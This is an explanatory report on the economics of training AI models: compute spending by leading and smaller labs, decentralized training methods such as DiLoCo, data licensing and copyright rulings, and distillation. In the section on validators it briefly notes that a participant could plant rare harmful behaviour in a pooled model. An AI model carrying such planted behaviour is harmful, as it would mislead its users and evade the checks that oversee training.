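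### Inventing better methods with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a lab can make up for such a disadvantage by using its compute more efficiently.

An efficiency improvement narrows the relative gap between two labs only if it helps the smaller one more. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and a new method doubles what each unit achieves. If both adopt it, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20, and the leader is still ten times ahead. To catch up, the follower would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's.

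A follower can invent its own ways to save computing resources. A lab that is short of chips has a strong reason to look for them, and it can take risks that would be too expensive on a much larger training run. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which stores less information for each token while a model runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

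Epoch AI nevertheless expects compute-rich labs to invent faster. Researchers need compute to test whether an idea still works at a large scale, and most research money goes to these tests. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also save more in larger training runs. The richest labs can also hire the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and their pay is still about double after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China.

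History also supports this conclusion, since OpenAI and Google developed the transformer, scaling laws (which relate a model's performance to its compute) and reasoning models. But Epoch admits that some of these may not have required much compute to discover, and the transformer paper's experiments were tiny by current standards. I would not put much weight on this history, and I find the argument about testing at scale stronger.

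### Copying the leaders' methods

Copying a model costs less than inventing one, and labs have done it repeatedly. RoseTTAFold, the academic rival to AlphaFold, appeared within about seven months of AlphaFold 2, although DeepMind had published only a rough outline of its design. RoseTTAFold was good but less accurate, with an average score of 80.3% against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute. Knowing that something is possible helps a lot, because a lab can then commit people and chips to it without fearing a dead end.

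However, Epoch AI points out that a lab which learned every detail of a rival's method on release day would still need about three months to train its own version. Epoch's trend has the largest training runs growing fivefold a year, so they would grow by half in that time. Frontier labs also learn from smaller labs. They read their papers, hire their staff as well as losing people to them, and can reverse-engineer their models, most easily when the weights are public. An open-weight developer therefore shares its cost-saving methods with the companies it is trying to catch.

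If followers could copy most of what they needed, they would also spend a smaller share on experiments and a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%, and MiniMax's share is similar to Z.ai's when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. The followers may also have run some experiments on things the leaders had not done, in which case a low share for final runs would not mean that copying had failed.

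Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much compute a follower can save by using public work alone. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations. Reaching the same score took 12 times less compute with the 2025 data than with the 2019 data, and 3.7 times less with the 2025 recipe than with the 2019 one. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

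That is far below sixfold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget for a final run, waiting for better methods to close the gap, would wait about 15 months at sixfold a year and more than three and a half years at just under twofold.

The slower rate is probably too pessimistic. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $22 by the formula above and is 400,000 times less than R1's training used. The runs also covered only pre-training, while many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. Patel and Han note that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, which small experiments cannot capture. On the other hand, careful data filtering may matter less for large models. The gap between the rates still gives some idea of how much a follower's prospects depend on unpublished methods.

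Epoch concludes that neither invention nor copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute, and that training on a stronger model's outputs narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. Epoch calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that changes the picture. Its argument also has a weakness, because it compares whole compute budgets. A frontier lab spends much of its compute on serving customers, and a follower that leaves this to other hosts can put more of its own compute into research. This helps only a little, since Anthropic's research already accounted for $4.1 billion of its roughly $6.8 billion in compute spending in 2025.

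### AI that speeds up research

Epoch wrote in April 2026 that frontier labs might widen their lead by using more of the best AI systems to do their research, though it thought the effect was not yet decisive. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported evidence that the effect has grown.

After Anthropic gave it access to internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026) and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate is uncertain, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the internal evidence as open to several interpretations.

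Readers cannot check most of that evidence because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies keep secrets for many reasons, but this one fits the idea that know-how is now among a frontier lab's most valuable assets.

OpenAI has also published how well 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the models' prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Progress on measures of what the finished models can do has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why, so this is weaker evidence of a widening gap than METR's.

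A smaller developer can pay to use the leaders' released models to write its code and analyse its experiments, so it gets some of the gain. But an AI system that proposes ten times as many experiments is most useful to a lab with enough chips to run them.

### What $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion buy

The table shows the largest final run that each of three compute budgets would pay for, at $2 an hour and 25% utilisation. The middle column applies if somebody else has done all the experiments and the run works the first time. The last column applies if the developer spends 9.6% to 22.6% of its budget on the final run, as the three companies did.

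| Compute budget | Everything on one final run | With experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.4–1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| $100 million | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.4–1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1 billion | 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.4–1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

With $10 million, a developer can adapt existing models many times over or train a small one from scratch. In principle, it could also match the size of R1's training if it copied a complete recipe without mistakes. That is optimistic, since the final run of Apertus's large model alone would cost about $12 million at these prices, and the model did not compete with the best open models.

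A budget of $100 million covers a training run at least as large as R1's, including experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai each became a serious open developer on $100 million to $200 million a year. The price has probably risen since, because Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. To keep the same distance from them, a company would have needed roughly $400 million to $900 million in 2026. In late 2026, $100 million a year more plausibly buys a strong specialised model, or a general one well behind the leaders.

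At $1 billion, the final run could reach 4 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which overlaps with the range Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models. A newcomer could therefore train at frontier scale, but with a quarter of what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025 and without Anthropic's accumulated results. Whether that yields a frontier model depends on the people it can hire, and Dylan Patel has remarked that most of the people it would need already work at four companies. Staff and other costs would bring the total to between $1.7 billion and $2.4 billion, if spending splits in the same proportions as at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai.

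Different prices in the formula could make all these runs about half or twice as large, but the developer's knowledge matters more. Between R1's release in January 2025 and December 2026, methods that improved sixfold a year would have made each operation about 30 times as effective, while the gains Patel and Han found in public recipes and data would have made it about three times as effective. The same $9 million run could produce a very good model or a rather ordinary one, depending on how much the team can learn about the methods behind that difference.

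## Training one model across many separate sites

A developer that cannot pay for a large training run might borrow the machines. Universities, companies and gamers own GPUs that sit idle for part of the day, and several start-ups already train models on scattered machines connected over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, a standard NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The largest site has less than 2% of that capacity. Pooling even a small part of the rest would give smaller developers a lot of compute, if the machines could work together over slow connections.

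### Why training normally needs one building

In ordinary training, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and reads a different batch of text. It then computes a gradient, the set of changes to the weights that would help the model predict that batch better. The groups average their gradients, apply the same update to every copy and start the next step. In a large data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

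A gradient contains one number for every parameter. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 4 bytes each, that is 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. Sending it takes about a second between machines in a data centre, where links carry tens of gigabytes a second, and 320 seconds over a 1 Gbit/s internet connection. If the machines need 10 seconds to compute a step, they spend 97% of their time waiting for data over the slower connection. Over 100,000 steps, sending the gradients takes just over a year, and receiving the averaged results can double that.

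Home connections are even slower. Epoch AI assumes an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about eight days per update and 5,000 years in total.

Ordinary training also stops whenever one machine fails, because every group must finish a step before any can start the next. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A company that owns its cluster can swap in a spare machine and restart from a saved copy of the model. Volunteers' computers join and leave much more often, and nobody can require volunteers to keep them connected.

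### Many local steps, then one shared update

Most internet-wide training builds on a method from Google DeepMind that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
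3. Site i subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average these differences over all k sites: Δ = (1/k) Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. They update the shared weights using Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and four sites end the round with 0.46, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.43. The sites lowered the weight by 0.05 on average, so the simplest update would move the shared weight to 0.45. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which moves the weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

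With H = 500, the machines in the earlier example compute for 5,000 seconds and then send for 320, so sending takes 6% of the time instead of 97%. Over 100,000 steps they make only 200 exchanges, which take less than 18 hours in total.

The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which could make the final model worse, but this did little harm in the original tests. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of next words a model is still undecided between, so lower is better. A model trained across eight sites that synchronised every 500 steps reached 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

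Adding sites helps less and less. Going from 8 sites to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that training on eight sites instead of one is equivalent to cutting the compute budget by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a centralised one. This extrapolates far beyond the original measurement, so the true penalty could be quite different.

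### What compression adds

Sites can also send less in each exchange. They can round each number to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and keep the rest to add to the next round's. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combine all of this. They divide the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send the 64 largest from each, using 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position:

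uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

That is a 146-fold reduction, which would cut the 320 seconds in the example to about 2. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) refines the method by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues, so the machines hardly wait.

DiLoCo still requires every site to hold the whole model. During training, a site stores the weights, the gradient and usually two running averages, which take about 16 bytes per parameter. A 72-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.2 terabytes, far more than any gaming card holds. Another approach gives each participant only a few of the model's layers. Each machine processes its layers and passes the result to the next machine. This requires communication for every small batch, so developers have to compress these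 intermediate results too. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) compresses them by a factor of about 100.

### The largest runs so far

The table estimates compute with a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for every training token.

| Run | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 at once, approved in advance |
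| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved in advance |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | At least 70 in all, with updates from up to 20 used per round |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330, mostly with consumer GPUs |

INTELLECT-1 showed that a model of useful size could be trained this way, but inefficiently. Its sites computed for about 38 minutes and then spent more than 8 minutes synchronising. The model was also weak for its size. According to Epoch AI, it performed about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, although the Alibaba model used a similar amount of compute.

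Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI trained through a network called Templar, appears to hold the record. Each participant needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, so they used data-centre servers rather than home computers. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and took 70 seconds to exchange updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues say the connections were ordinary internet links with download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second, but this doesn't fit their other figures. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant downloads up to 20 of them. Downloading all 20 would take more than ten minutes at 500 megabits a second, but about 80 seconds at 500 megabytes a second. The reported time is close to 80 seconds, so the links were probably much faster than a home connection.

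On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Covenant scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2, an open model of similar size trained in one cluster. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and a Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2%, about what random guessing among four answers would give. After fine-tuning, Covenant's chat version solved 63.9% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's. Pooled training can therefore roughly match centralised training of the same size, though Llama 2 dates from July 2023.

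Pluralis-8B is much smaller but closer to borrowing people's own computers. Over 40 days, participants joined 669 times and left 607 times, about one departure every 95 minutes. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages, each copied across several machines, and the software sent work around machines that had left. The model learned almost as well as one trained centrally on the same data. But for the same computing capacity, the network processed only 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s.

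Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pre-training does. Participants use the current model to generate attempts at problems and send back only the text, which is a small amount of data. A central group of machines then updates the weights. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 participants this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, and they supplied four times as much compute as the central machines. But Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

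### The record against a frontier run

Covenant-72B's compute would cost about $1.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour, using the earlier formula for pricing training runs. DeepSeek-R1 used about eight times as much compute. Kaplan gives 10^26 FLOP, about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute, as the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

An open project with ordinary machines in one place has also passed it. Marin, which began at Stanford, started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026, on chips that the family foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive donated. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 1 December as the planned end of pre-training. The run uses 11 NVIDIA systems of 72 GPUs each and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report.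 That is more than five times Covenant's total, so a single donor with 792 chips provided more compute for open models than the largest pooled network did.

### How much further it could go

The developers are optimistic. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle remains. Brukhman's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) goes further, describing a third competitor gaining on the US and China. Brukhman is an investor and Pluralis has a commercial interest in the idea, so neither is a neutral judge.

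Epoch AI largely agrees with them about the technology. It concludes that combining the known compression methods should make it possible to train far larger models than INTELLECT-1, although nobody has tested all the methods together at scale. It has doubts about how many machines a network can attract. In December 2025 the largest pooled runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held.

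Two precedents suggest how large a network could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Training at that speed for 100 days would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of Kaplan's limit. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based on these precedents, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

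The Bitcoin comparison seems too generous, because miners invested on a huge scale in machines bought specifically to earn the network's payments, whereas the case for pooled training rests mainly on spare capacity. The growth trend may also have slowed. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, pooled runs would only keep pace with the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the 20-fold figure depends heavily on the very small projects of 2020.

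### Large firms can use the same methods

*DiLoCo* came from Google, which has a use for it because the largest labs increasingly need more electricity than one site can supply. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) therefore distinguishes training by one large company across its own data centres from training by a community over the internet, though the same algorithms help with both.

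NVIDIA reports that it trained a version of its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In this newer version of DiLoCo, no site waits for the others. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and leaves out any that have failed. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

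The method helps most on very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In Google's simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), such a cluster did useful work 40% of the time when all its chips ran in step and 86% of the time when they ran in 16 independent groups.

DiLoCo arguably helps small developers more than large companies, because a group of volunteers, unlike a large company, cannot build a fast private network. But large companies still gain from it, and they have far more chips to connect.

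### Who supplies the machines, and who checks their work

The earliest projects relied on goodwill. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run that volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days. A standard eight-GPU server would have taken more than three months. The organisers approved each participant and trusted the results.

Covenant AI opened its run to anyone and paid contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. Payment attracts better machines than goodwill does, but it makes the supply depend on the price of a token. It also gives people a reason to cheat, by copying someone else's update or sending junk. Covenant's defence is a program called a validator, which does the following in each round:

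- It applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the model's predictions improve on a small sample of text.
- It compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Someone who did the assigned work should do better on the assigned text, so the opposite result earns a negative score.
- It rescales unusually large updates so that no single participant can dominate the average.

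These tests should catch laziness and crude sabotage. They would be less likely to catch a participant who trained honestly but also taught the model some rare, harmful behaviour, because the model's average predictions would hardly change. The validator also decides whose work counts, so the network is less decentralised than it looks from its list of participants.

Attracting enough machines was still a problem. Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule because they had fewer participants than planned.

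### Whether scattered GPUs are cheaper

Prime Intellect argues that training across sites can save money by using idle machines, such as the spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount and can take back at any moment. Erben, Mayer and Jacobsen (2023) found that image, language and speech models could cost less to train on groups of cheap interruptible machines than on more powerful centralised hardware, though the models they tested were much smaller than today's.

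In each round of Covenant-72B's training, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates, but the validator used only 16.9 of them. After also accounting for communication time, about 65% of the chips' time went into the model. If the owners could have rented out their servers for $2 per GPU-hour, each useful GPU-hour cost about $3.10. So the network was probably more expensive than a rented cluster, and buyers of its token in effect covered the difference.

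Home computers are more likely to be idle, and their owners have already paid for them. Suppose that 12 gaming cards can do the work of one data-centre GPU, and that each uses 0.4 kilowatts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Together they would use 96 cents of electricity an hour. At Pluralis's 63% efficiency, matching the data-centre GPU would take 19 cards and $1.52 of electricity an hour. That is about a quarter less than the $2 rental price, but it doesn't include any payment to the owners. If electricity cost half as much, the hourly bill would fall to 76 cents.

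The advantage therefore comes almost entirely from machines that would otherwise be idle. Few data-centre GPUs are idle when AI companies are bidding for every available chip, as they were in late 2026.

### Who owns the result

Covenant AI published its model's weights under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use them commercially, so it cannot earn back the cost of training by charging for access.

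Pluralis proposes to solve this by giving each participant only one stage of the model. People then have to use the model through the network, which can charge them and share the income among those who trained it. A group holding all seven stages between them could still assemble a copy, but *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a way to prevent this. Contributors also have to trust Pluralis, whose own services save the run's checkpoints and decide which machines may join.

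If this works, many people could share ownership of a model that none of them could afford to train alone. Avraham and colleagues present this as a route to open-source training at the frontier, but nobody could download the model's weights, so it would not be open-weight and rival hosts could not sell access to it at the cost of running it. It would be a closed model whose price depended on how its many owners chose to run the network.

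## Training data that is free, bought or copied from other models

A pooled network still needs training data. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and that much text costs almost nothing to download. Other kinds of training data are expensive, and several smaller developers have been accused of getting theirs by copying the answers of stronger models.

### Four kinds of data

Web text is the cheapest training data. The non-profit Common Crawl has published copies of a large part of the web for well over a decade, and anyone can download them. The main cost is filtering, which removes most of the text because the pages are full of adverts, duplicates and spam.

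Licensed text comes from publishers, newspapers and forums that sell access to their archives. Expert-written examples are worked answers by doctors, lawyers or programmers, and the developer pays for each one. If a company wants 10,000 of them and each takes two hours at $80 an hour, it will pay $1.6 million, more than the hypothetical insurance company spent on its whole fine-tuning project.

The fourth kind is the practice environment, a task that a model can attempt repeatedly, with its results checked automatically. One for software might be a copy of a program with a known bug, plus tests that pass only when the bug is gone. Somebody has to build the copy, write the tests and make sure the model can't pass them without fixing the bug. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments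 over the following year. That is over four times what Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025.

By 2026 the bottleneck seems to be the expensive data, such as expert examples and environments. The three versions of Claude Sonnet that Kaplan described were nearly identical after pre-training, and most of the differences between them came from later training, which uses this data. Web text is limited too. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, as saying that the world's usable training data is almost used up. He credits a new training method with getting the effect of 40 trillion units of data (presumably tokens) out of 20 trillion. He was promoting his own company's model, but the complaint is common. A shortage of web text affects all developers alike, whereas only rich companies can spend a billion dollars on environments.

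### The open collections

Three collections show how much text a developer can have for nothing.

| Collection | Publisher and year | Size | What it admits | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Hugging Face, 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | Web pages from Common Crawl, whatever their copyright status | SmolLM, on a filtered subset |
| Common Corpus | Pleias, a French start-up, 2024 | About 2 trillion tokens | Public-domain or openly licensed text | Pleias models of up to 3 billion parameters |
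| Common Pile | EleutherAI and partners, 2025 | 8 terabytes | Public-domain or openly licensed text | Comma, 7 billion parameters |

FineWeb's developers trained a small model on each version of the data and kept the filters that raised the model's scores. To make FineWeb-Edu, a subset of about 1.3 trillion tokens, they used Meta's Llama 3 to rate pages for educational value and trained a small classifier on the ratings. The quality of this free collection therefore depends partly on a model that cost a great deal to train. FineWeb's licence covers the collection but gives no rights in the pages, which still belong to whoever wrote them.

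Common Corpus and Common Pile avoid that problem by leaving out most of the web and relying on old books and newspapers, government documents, open-access science and freely licensed code. The two Comma models, trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens, did about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The Comma models were weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because few personal blogs and hobby forums carry an open licence. This is a respectable result, but Llama 2 came out in 2023. Common Corpus also holds only a tenth as much text as Kimi K3 was trained on, going by Huang's remark.

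Newer collections go beyond ordinary web pages. Hugging Face's FinePDFs, released in September 2025, contains about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files. The Apertus project has published the data used to train version 1.5, including images and sound. Patel and Han's tests of successive collections showed that public data has improved. But all of this data is for pre-training, and nothing of comparable size exists for expert examples and environments.

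### What respecting opt-outs cost Apertus

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions of these files retroactively. If a newspaper had blocked AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages even from crawls made years before the block.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. With 40% of the data in other languages, the overall loss was around 6%:

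0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 4% = 6.4%

A developer with 15 trillion tokens can do without that many. The harm depends more on which pages it loses. In an earlier experiment, researchers at the Swiss universities behind Apertus trained models with and without the sites that had opted out. Leaving those sites out hardly changed the models' general knowledge, but it made them worse in fields such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best text.

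The loss of free web text will probably grow. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, found in 2024 that opt-outs covered about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, but more than 28% of the text from its best-maintained sources. Old crawls remain available to everyone, including developers who ignore the opt-outs, but new pages are getting harder to collect without a contract.

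### Paying for text

The prices of such contracts mostly come from press reports.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins, a book publisher | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years |

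A company that signed the first three deals would pay about $130 million a year. That is nearly all of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, and less than 2% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Licences are fixed costs like training, so they weigh most on firms with few customers. (Some of the money buys the right to show articles in a chatbot's answers, which a model builder without a chatbot doesn't need.)

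The courts decide whether a company has to pay for training data. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed copying. He extended this to printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, but not to the millions of copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

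Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in California, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case. He stressed that the authors suing Meta had presented too little evidence, and that a flood of machine-written books could harm the market for theirs. Earlier that year, a judge in Delaware had rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, a start-up that copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a rival legal search tool. None of these trial rulings binds the other judges.

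If the rulings mean that training on lawfully bought books is fair use, that applies to small developers as well as to Anthropic. Buying half a million second-hand books at $20 each and scanning them at $10 each would cost $15 million. That is a hundredth of the settlement, and several of the companies in this market could afford it.

The opposite reading is that legal risk favours large firms. Damages depend mainly on the number of works, not the size of the firm. Even at the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages for half a million books would be $375 million. Anthropic could pay four times that and stay in business. Ross Intelligence shut down in 2021, years before the judgment in its case, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

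Both readings have some merit, depending on the type of developer. A firm that buys its books and keeps its data private gains most from the California rulings. A fully open developer gains less, because fair use may not cover the copies it would have to share so that others could rebuild its model. Websites may also refuse crawlers from a developer that wins on copyright. The rules are stricter in Europe, where EU law lets owners opt out of commercial text mining and a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. On that reasoning, publishing the weights of such a model might count as distributing the lyrics, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

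### How distillation works

A developer can avoid much of this expense by letting a stronger model write the examples. In the original form of distillation, the student model sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces

L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token w* that the teacher actually wrote, so training reduces −log q(w*) instead. Averaged over many answers, the second quantity equals the first. A distiller who sees only text can therefore make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more of it.

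In practice the work goes roughly like this:

1. The developer assembles questions in the areas where the student is weak, such as competition maths or bug fixing.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the reasoning steps if it can get them.
3. It discards answers that fail a check, such as maths with the wrong result or code that doesn't run.
4. It fine-tunes the student to reproduce what is left.
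5. It may then use the teacher as a marker, which grades the student's own attempts and so supplies rewards for reinforcement learning.

In January 2025, DeepSeek openly fine-tuned smaller models, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on 800,000 examples written mostly by its own model, R1. Epoch AI compared the results on three tests: AIME (a hard school maths competition), MATH (a broader set of maths problems) and GPQA (PhD-level science questions).

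| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student kept 95% of the teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on the two harder tests. Even the 32B student, which is almost as large as the part of R1 that works on any one token, lost nine points on GPQA. R1 has 671 billion parameters in all and can store far more facts, which may explain that loss. (Epoch AI describes the students as learning from R1's full probabilities. DeepSeek's own account is of ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, so the results are a fair guide to what an outsider with only text could do.)

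The compute saved by distillation varies widely by test. Epoch AI estimates that a distilled model needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less for MATH, which suggests that one test is a poor guide. Epoch AI also found that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods used. OpenAI's small "mini" models also come close to the large ones they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only 56% of the time.

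Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute needs severalfold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. Distilled models also tend to do better on popular tests than in general use, and they are often poor at recalling facts.

### The price of the answers

DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. If a developer bought that much output from a closed model at $15 per million tokens, it would pay

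4,000 million ÷ 1 million × $15 = $60,000

This is the cheapest item in any budget so far, about the same as the insurance company's GPU bill. A developer that uses an open model as the teacher pays even less, $2,000 for the same 4 billion tokens at the 50 cents per million assumed earlier.

Another model's answers are cheap to buy because its owner charges by the token and spreads the cost of research and training over all its customers. A company that distils the model, by training its own model on those answers, pays as one customer but gets much of what the research produced. Closed labs therefore forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models. They have been accusing specific companies of doing so since at least January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

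### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. In September, Anthropic attributed over 150 million more exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Now財經's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* (2026).

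The table converts these counts to dollars at $15 per million tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI took from Lambert.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | $22,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | $510,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | $2 million |
| Alibaba | 150 million | 1.5 trillion | $22.5 million |

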